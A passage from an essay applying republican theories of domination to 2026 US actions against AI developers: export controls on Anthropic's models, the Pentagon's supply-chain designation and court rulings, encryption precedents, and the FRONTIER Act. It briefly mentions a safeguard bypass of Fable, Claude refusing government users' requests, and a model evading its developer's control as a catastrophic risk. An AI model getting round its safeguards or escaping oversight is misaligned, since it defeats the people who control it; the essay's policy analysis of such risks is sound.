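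The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best evidence. If it is right, switching Fable off deprived attackers of nothing they could not get elsewhere. But officials could have been more worried about the next bypass than this one. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards prevent the public from using what Anthropic calls the most effective hacking model in existence. A minor bypass might reasonably alarm someone who did not know how many more serious ones there were.

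It is also unclear who assessed the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation. He denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". They may have reached that view only after the letter went out, and strong safeguards can still be too weak for a dangerous enough model. But nobody outside the government can tell how the centre's findings led to the order.

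The order may have been right on the merits. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" or might have happened under another president. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the process, which it thought should be statutory, transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". This is close to Pettit's distinction between a bad use of power and an arbitrary power, so even if Lutnick was right about Fable, we still need to know what would have stopped him if he had been wrong.

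### What the law allowed

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The export regulations allow BIS to use such a letter to tell an individual company privately that a transaction now needs a licence when it previously did not, without first announcing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step towards a public restriction. None had been as broad as this one, which covered foreign nationals everywhere, whereas earlier letters had named specific buyers.

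Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers military-intelligence use by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for restricting a Canadian programmer in Toronto. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

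Both provisions concern exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet involves one. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably count. But a customer who sends questions to Anthropic's computers receives only answers, never the weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

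The government could reply that access sometimes does reveal the technology. In "distillation", someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. A determined engineer can do that, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from this kind of export. The essay concludes that the risk of distillation should not make a chat session a release either.

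Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be technology. This would justify controlling some of Fable's answers, but it would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. He concludes that the legal framework was "facially plausible" but that the letter was "standardless".

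Few people outside the Commerce Department took part in the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that none of them has to approve an is-informed letter. A decision on a licence application therefore gets more scrutiny from other officials than a decision to require a licence. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One was whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 sets out for emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

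Courts have a smaller role here than in most of American government. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export-control decisions, with two exceptions, from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those parts require agencies to consult the public before making rules, let people challenge agency decisions in court, and allow a judge to set a decision aside as "arbitrary". An appendix to a 1991 report by the National Academies describes the same exemption in the previous export-control statute and argues that judges could safely do more if they kept to non-political questions. A plaintiff today can still try to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but cannot argue only that it weighed the evidence badly.

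### A lawsuit that ended with the ban

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that a company cannot regain ground lost while AI is advancing so fast. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable, argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, and asked the court to set the order aside. It said it would also ask the court to block enforcement while the case proceeded.

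Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion later dropped its case before any judge had ruled on whether remote access is an export or on any other substantive issue. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left that question open.

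A government can end most lawsuits against an order by lifting it. The shorter the ban, the less likely a court is to rule on it, so officials could impose several short bans without a court ever deciding whether they had the authority to. American courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a judgment. But someone has to keep paying lawyers to argue the case, and Legion had little commercial reason to do so once it had its models back.

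A short ban also does less damage than a long one, and a judge can issue a temporary order within days. Even so, Legion went to court on the eleventh day. Under republican theory, officials must expect that somebody could stop them in time for it to matter, even if not every challenge succeeds, and the June case gives them little reason to expect that.

Anthropic was the obvious plaintiff but did not sue, although it was already in two courts challenging the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic pointed them to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". It may have judged that talking would be quicker, and it was probably right. But the right to sue the government is less useful to a company that needs a favour from it.

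### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so "at their request". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release.

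The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, then told it when to go ahead, without sending a public order or openly relying on any statute. That practice amounts to a licensing regime, and it is harder to contest than the June 12 letter. Lutnick cited provisions that a lawyer could argue he had exceeded, whereas a critic of the GPT-5.6 request would have had trouble identifying what to challenge.

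The framework that was supposed to standardize such requests is still secret. The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. Several senators wrote to ask for information. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

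Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government promptly produced 132 pages but blacked out nearly all the useful parts, leaving little more than the names of two officials involved. Deana El-Mallawany, the organisation's lead lawyer, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the White House later declined to produce key documents.

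There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, as in the example of Vera's licence, partly because developers could train their models to do well on them. But a hacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing which agency decides, how long it may take, or what happens to a company that declines to take part.

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of what secrecy makes possible. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" shortly before an election, leave out its Democratic counterpart, and tell nobody. The center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. For a republican theorist, it is bad enough that the public has no way to prevent it and might never find out.

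### Agreeing under an implied threat

If OpenAI freely agreed to delay GPT-5.6, it is not obvious that anyone interfered with it. People who willingly give up an option are not dominated by whoever suggested doing so. The administration's use of "voluntary" depends on this reasoning.

Kessler's testimony makes it difficult to accept. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that companies now know BIS could use them if a developer strays from the process in the executive order. On Pettit's definition, a credible threat to remove an option already interferes with the choice. After June 12, a developer could still wait, but it could no longer release a model immediately without risking the loss of that model.

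OpenAI may still have been glad to cooperate. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years before the order, and AI companies have their own reasons for wanting to know whether a model is dangerous. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure how much the threat influenced its decision. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The government then imposed the export controls. When OpenAI received its own request two weeks later, it had good reason to consider what might happen if it refused.

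Unlike Andrea, who set the terms on which Bob kept the key to her alcohol cupboard, OpenAI did not set the terms of its delay. If OpenAI had withdrawn its agreement, the department would still have had its tools.

Every law works by threats. A driver who stops at a red light partly to avoid a fine has not really been given a choice, but no republican thinks traffic lights dominate her. She is free because the traffic laws are public, apply to everybody and are subject to control by courts and voters. The word "voluntary" matters because a truly voluntary scheme could do without those controls, since anyone who disliked it could stay out. A scheme backed by a threat needs them as much as any other law does, and this one lacks most of them.

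The same doubt applies to the promises that ended the ban. Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic added that it would give officials expanded early access to models, set up teams to work on shared government priorities, and supply computing power for government research. It made these commitments while its best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, though some of them continued existing work and it might have offered the rest anyway. Spencer Fane also points out that Lutnick addressed the final letter to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, whom the administration had targeted. Republican theorists have long held that people subject to another's power learn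 to choose carefully who speaks for them.

### The order under the three accounts

Pettit counts domination as a wrong only to natural persons, so the verdicts that follow are about people more than about Anthropic. They include the foreign engineers who could not use the models they had helped to build, Legion's owners and developers, and customers who lost a tool overnight. (Foreign users raise a further difficulty, since they have no vote in the country that cut them off.)

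The government can cite some of the known rules that Lovett's procedural account requires. The statute and regulations are public, and exporters have known about is-informed letters for years. But a company that had read all the published rules in May 2026 would have learned that potential access is not a release and that cloud services fall outside the rules. It would not have learned how serious a jailbreak has to be before the department acts. The existing rules were also not very effective, because there was hardly any judicial review to correct mistakes.

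On this account, the handling of GPT-5.6 was worse, even though the interference harmed OpenAI less than it harmed Anthropic, because the standard that governed the model's release was entirely secret.

The order is most likely to count as non-arbitrary on the interest-tracking account. Almost everybody, Anthropic included, would avow an interest in keeping a powerful hacking tool away from hostile armies, and the order plausibly served that interest. But Pettit's 1997 test also requires something that forces officials to serve it, and the constraints here were weak. The department did not have to consult other agencies and had little to fear from judges. Members of Congress could demand answers but could not reverse the decision without passing a law.

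The strongest pressure probably came from the market. Rozenshtein notes that a prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. This pressure does constrain officials, and it may help explain why the ban lasted only eighteen days, but it protects companies according to their importance. A start-up with one good model and no allies among the country's cybersecurity executives could stay banned for much longer without putting pressure on anyone in Washington.

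On the popular-control account, the order had democratic origins. Voters elected a president, who appointed Lutnick, and an elected Congress passed the statute in 2018. Congress also provided some of the contestation that Pettit expects. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. But questions and complaints give the public influence over the department without giving it control, and citizens cannot direct a policy when they have never seen its criteria.

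It is harder to say whether the order passes Pettit's tough luck test, because there is evidence on both sides. The first warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious wish to harm it, and the government soon held back OpenAI's model too. But Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities. He also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building".

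Hegseth's hostility would not matter if a fair official would have issued the same order. To check this, we would need to know the standard and how rival models scored on it. In their letter, the House members asked for this information, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all in the same way. Without an answer, Anthropic's foreign engineers have no good reason to attribute their exclusion to bad luck. The order therefore fails the test as things stand, even if nobody in the government bore the company ill will.

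### Whether lifting the order ended the domination

Lutnick ended the interference when he withdrew the controls, but whether he also ended the domination depends on what he could do next. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his June 26 letter he had reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". In the June 30 letter he reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition could cover almost anything. Anthropic can try to avoid triggering the second by keeping its commitments, although the public does not know their exact terms.

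He would have kept the power even if he had left those sentences out, because it comes from the statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the 2018 act has no expiry date, unlike the export-control laws before it. Bove refers to an "overhanging risk" that the government could turn Anthropic's models off "whenever it sees fit", which is, probably unintentionally, a fair paraphrase of what republicans mean by domination.

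Any serious licensing authority must be able to recall a product that turns out to be dangerous, so one could object that a reserved power proves nothing. A republican has no objection to a power of recall, but wants public criteria for using it, a hearing, and an appeal that can succeed while it still matters. Spencer Fane finds no criteria, notice, hearing or appeal in the June 30 letter. Another objection is that the June order angered allies and made the industry nervous, so the government will hesitate to repeat it. Perhaps it will, but the government would still have the power to impose another ban, just as a master who has found whipping expensive still has power over his slaves.

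American businesses have begun to plan for the possibility that the government will shut down an AI model. In July, when all of Anthropic's models were available, the law firm Spencer Fane advised companies that build on AI models to write contracts specifying who bears the loss if the government shuts a model down, and to consider requiring suppliers to show that they can switch to another.

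## Judicial review: encryption licences in the 1990s and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Legion's case over the June order ended before any judge ruled on it, so it doesn't show how American courts would treat a contested AI licence. Two other disputes are more informative. In the 1990s, a mathematician and a law professor challenged the licences the US government required for exporting encryption software. In 2026, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions.

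### What a court must be able to do

A right to sue may give people influence over an official without giving them control. Judicial review amounts to control only if a judge can rule while the decision still matters and can find out what the official knew and why he acted. The judge must also apply a test that a bad decision would fail, and make an order that the official cannot evade.

Strength in one of these respects doesn't make up for weakness in another. A judge who reads every classified file can do little to check the government if she has to accept any reason that mentions national security. If a court applies a strict test but rules three years late, its decision may help later applicants but not the one who brought the case.

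### Film censors and the Freedman safeguards

The US Supreme Court set out some of these requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but the Court still reversed his conviction, because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to sue, prove his case, and wait for as long as the courts took.

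The Court held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The judge must decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) adds that, under later cases, the licensing law must also contain clear standards for approval and denial.

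These rules come close to what republicans want. The censors had never seen Freedman's film, so the Court considered what they could have done to him. In a 1988 case about permits for newspaper racks, the Court reasoned that unchecked discretion over licences can lead people to censor themselves even if no official ever abuses it. Pettit makes a similar argument about the kindly master, whose power constrains the slave even if he never uses it.

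### Bernstein and Junger

In the early 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the rules prevented him from teaching his own algorithm, presenting it at conferences or posting it in online discussion groups.

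A district court agreed in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a similar ruling by two votes to one. It applied the *Freedman* safeguards to the export rules and found that they failed. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. There was no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, nor any firm deadline for an internal appeal, and an applicant who lost could not get meaningful review in court. (The exemption from ordinary review that now makes the June 2026 order hard to challenge had a predecessor in these rules, and the panel counted it against the government.)

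The panel could reach this result without knowing anything about codebreaking or deciding whether Snuffle would help terrorists, because anyone can tell whether a rule contains a deadline by reading it.

However, later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. After the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the case went back to the district court, and no new appeal ruling replaced the withdrawn opinion. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

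Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling still stands, but it protects applicants less than *Bernstein* did. The judges added that courts should consider what source code does, as well as what it expresses, when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. They did not decide whether the licensing scheme needed the *Freedman* safeguards, and they sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. Unlike *Bernstein*, which was about how much power the officials had, *Junger* was mostly about whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict the code.

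### Whether the reasoning extends to model weights

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, which engineers write, read and discuss. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers are used to instruct a machine rather than to inform a person. In this respect weights resemble object code, to which the *Bernstein* panel did not extend its ruling.

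This seems right about most uses of weights, but it doesn't settle whether licensing a model restricts speech. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, as an amplified form of their own speech, and to consider its readers' rights. A customer who loses access to a model might therefore have a better free-speech claim than the company that made it. Republican theorists would welcome this, since they care more about people than companies.

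Even if a court accepted that licensing restricts speech, it might not require the *Freedman* safeguards. The Supreme Court has not required them for content-neutral permits that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, such as permits for large gatherings in a park. A test of whether a model seeks power might also count as content-neutral. A test of whether the model explains how to make a bioweapon is harder to call neutral, because the examiner has to read the answers. If the restriction depends on content, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

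Mark and Scher think a well-drafted licensing law could pass this test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They also note that courts since *Bernstein* have usually upheld restrictions on code because of what it does, such as helping people make untraceable guns. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's recent rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download.

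In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes that lawmakers build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A republican has an additional reason to agree, because an official who can delay an application indefinitely has the same power over the applicant whether or not a court would consider the weights speech.

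The *Freedman* safeguards would need some adjustment for AI, however. If an office misses a deadline and a dangerous model's weights go online, nobody can get them back, whereas a bad film that reaches cinemas because a censor was late does limited harm, and the state can still prosecute the exhibitor. One solution would be to keep the deadline but let the office explain to a judge why it needs more time. The safeguards also protect only applicants, so a statute would have to provide a separate route to court for members of the public who think the office has approved a model carelessly.

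### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon dispute began as a disagreement between a customer and a supplier. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

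The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. According to the same court's March injunction (2026), no domestic company had ever received this label.

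The department acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions in different courts. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, which hears all challenges under the second statute.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and she held that it applies to covert acts, not open disagreements over a contract. It also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had signed a statement saying so, but Lin found no sign that anybody had considered such measures. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations assign such assessments to an intelligence official. The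 government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

Lin also found that the department had violated the Constitution in two ways, by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond before acting and by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive, not just that it could have. This is close to Pettit's tough luck test, except that Lin put the burden of proof on the government, which matters when officials hold most of the evidence.

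By contrast, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains its models to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. He rejected the due-process claim because the department had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

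The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different statutes. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. It also authorises a narrower measure, excluding a supplier from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. A customer does not usually dominate a seller by declining to buy, but a minister who tells thousands of other companies not to buy is using the power of the state, as Lin pointed out. The government did not try to defend that instruction.

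But the judges disagreed about why the department acted. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and no official had recorded any concern about its trustworthiness. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. These facts are hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage, but easier to reconcile with Katsas's narrower point that the department could not be sure Claude would follow instructions.

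### Deferring to officials on national security

Judges often defer to officials on national security because officials know more about it and answer to voters for the results. Lin accepted these reasons for deference. Mark and Scher think *Holder*, a terrorism case, would help a licensing office, but Lin cited it for the principle that security concerns do not justify judges abandoning their role. She found that the designation failed even with the greatest possible deference, because the government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

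Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes a way to reconcile two Supreme Court decisions that point to different outcomes here. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason was contrived. The essay's proposal that courts defer to expertise but not to pretext is attractive for AI licensing. If an office has tested a model and found that it helps people make nerve agents, a judge has good reason to respect the finding. An official who writes a risk assessment the business day after his superior announces the result, as Michael did, has not used whatever expertise he has.

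The department has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that national security cannot be "a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, describes a kind of private power that should also worry republicans, because citizens elect the people who command their armed forces but not Anthropic's managers. However, the department could escape Anthropic's power by buying from another supplier, which Lin's ruling explicitly allows.

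On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The full court had apparently not responded by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. The panel's ruling stands unless the full court agrees to rehear the case.

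### Speed, evidence, standards and remedies

The encryption cases were much too slow. Bernstein asked the State Department about Snuffle in 1992, sued in 1995, and won a short-lived victory in the court of appeals in 1999. Lin moved far more quickly, suspending the government's measures on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued and less than a month after Trump's announcement. But the June ban on Fable lasted only eighteen days. If Legion had waited as long after filing as Anthropic did, its order would have come ten days after the ban ended.

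Early relief also depends on the judges. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation before it, but agreed that the case needed a quick final decision. That decision took more than five months, and the designation stayed in force throughout. A developer whose model will be out of date in six months can lose most of what it was fighting for while it waits for a ruling. This is a strong reason to adopt *Freedman*'s rule that the official, not the applicant, must go to court.

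Bernstein needed hardly any secret evidence because he was challenging published rules, but Anthropic needed the department's reasons, which it did not have when it sued. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received a written determination dated March 3 only on March 19. The lawsuit forced the department to produce its records, which it filed publicly. They showed that its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum. There the department warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic's staff explained under oath that they could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim.

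This is the best evidence in either dispute that review can control officials. The department had made an error that the company could have corrected in an afternoon, and dropped it because a judge was going to examine it. Future licensing cases may be harder, since the evidence could be classified tests of what a model can do. A judge with clearance could examine them in private, but the applicant would have trouble rebutting results she had never seen.

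The courts also applied different tests. Under *Freedman*, courts consider whether a licensing system constrains the official, and a vague or open-ended system fails even if the official has good reasons. Lin and Katsas both reviewed a particular decision, which judges usually test by whether the official considered the right things and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. An honest official can pass this test and still be wrong, which is probably how it should be, because otherwise judges would be making the licensing decisions themselves. But the test only works if the law gives the judge a standard to compare the decision with, and a bare instruction to act "in the national interest" would not provide one.

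A company can win in court without getting the decision overturned. Lin set the designation aside and forbade the government to enforce it. But in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company. The court still left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. An official who expects a court to leave the decision in place has little reason to hear from the company first.

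Officials can also restrict the same product under another law. Around the time of Bernstein's first victory, President Clinton moved most encryption software from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. Anthropic defeated one designation in August but lost its challenge to the other in September, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude despite Lin's ruling. A licensing statute could reduce this problem if it were the only law under which officials could block a model for the risks the statute covers.

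### Who controls the judges

Giving courts this much power could make judges the new masters, a worry mentioned earlier in connection with Vera's appeal. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has developed it at length. People disagree in good faith about rights, including whether releasing a model is a form of speech. Judges disagree about them too, and they settle the matter by voting, as the D.C. Circuit did by two to one. It isn't obvious why the votes of a few judges whom voters can't remove should override those of a legislature that millions elected.

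Richard Bellamy, himself a republican theorist, makes a similar argument. According to Silva, he shares Pettit's ideal of non-domination but believes that political equality secures it. Pettit relies on courts and similar bodies to protect interests that citizens hold in common, but Bellamy doubts that there is an objective set of such interests for judges to find. He regards the impartiality of judges as something of a myth, and thinks that taking decisions away from ordinary politics weakens democracy. For Bellamy, a judge who strikes down a licensing law imposes one contestable view of the common interest on people who voted for another.

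Pettit replies that courts are only one of several channels of contestation. Silva lists others that Pettit relies on, such as ombudsmen, auditors, electoral commissions and social movements, with civil disobedience as a last resort. Pettit compares the electorate to an author and those who contest its decisions to editors, who can object to a law or have it changed but cannot write one. He thinks a democracy needs such editors because elections allow the people to act only as a whole, and a minority that keeps losing has no other way to make itself heard.

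The comparison with editors helps, but authors can usually overrule their editors. When the US Supreme Court strikes down a statute on constitutional grounds, Congress cannot restore it by an ordinary vote, and having an ombudsman does not change this. Pettit's reply is more convincing in countries where the legislature has the final decision. British judges, for instance, can declare that an act of Parliament violates human rights, but the act remains in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. This would reassure Bellamy more than Vera, whose opponents have controlled parliament for twenty years.

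The objection has much less force against review of an official's order. Waldron directs his argument at judges who overrule legislation, not at those who review what the executive does. On most points, Lin held Hegseth to conditions that Congress had written, including the definition of a supply-chain risk and the duty to consider milder measures. If Congress thinks she misread them, it can amend the statute. Without her review, the power she exercised would have stayed with Hegseth rather than passing to the voters. Deferring to an official is also not always democratic. If Frazier is right about the D.C. Circuit, its majority let the secretary do something Congress had not authorised.

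The distinction is not absolute. Lin's findings on free speech and due process rest on the Constitution, so Congress could not reverse them by amending the procurement laws. The *Bernstein* panel ruled against regulations that officials had written, but its reasoning would also have stopped Congress from enacting the same scheme. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by following Vagle's advice and putting deadlines, clear standards and a right of appeal in the licensing statute. Judges who enforced those provisions against an official would then be carrying out the legislature's instructions, without first having to decide whether model weights are speech.

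## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A bill now before Congress would give AI developers most of what the encryption exporters lacked, including deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a court. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that threatens a catastrophe, but each suspension would expire unless the Secretary justified it again. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees that day and lists no action since.

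The bill would let developers release models without asking permission. Larger developers would have to register and pay a fee, but the government could not refuse to register them. Under a section 8 emergency order, however, the developer of the named model would have to wait to release it until the Secretary lifts the order, a court strikes it down or it expires.

### What would trigger an order

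Section 8 applies to any company, regardless of size, that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Company size does matter elsewhere in the bill. The Secretary must find that developing, releasing or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

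- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is far more specific than "national security", so it comes closer to what Lovett's procedural account requires. But the numbers only measure how bad the harm would be. The bill sets no minimum probability, so a developer could not tell in advance whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would be "material".

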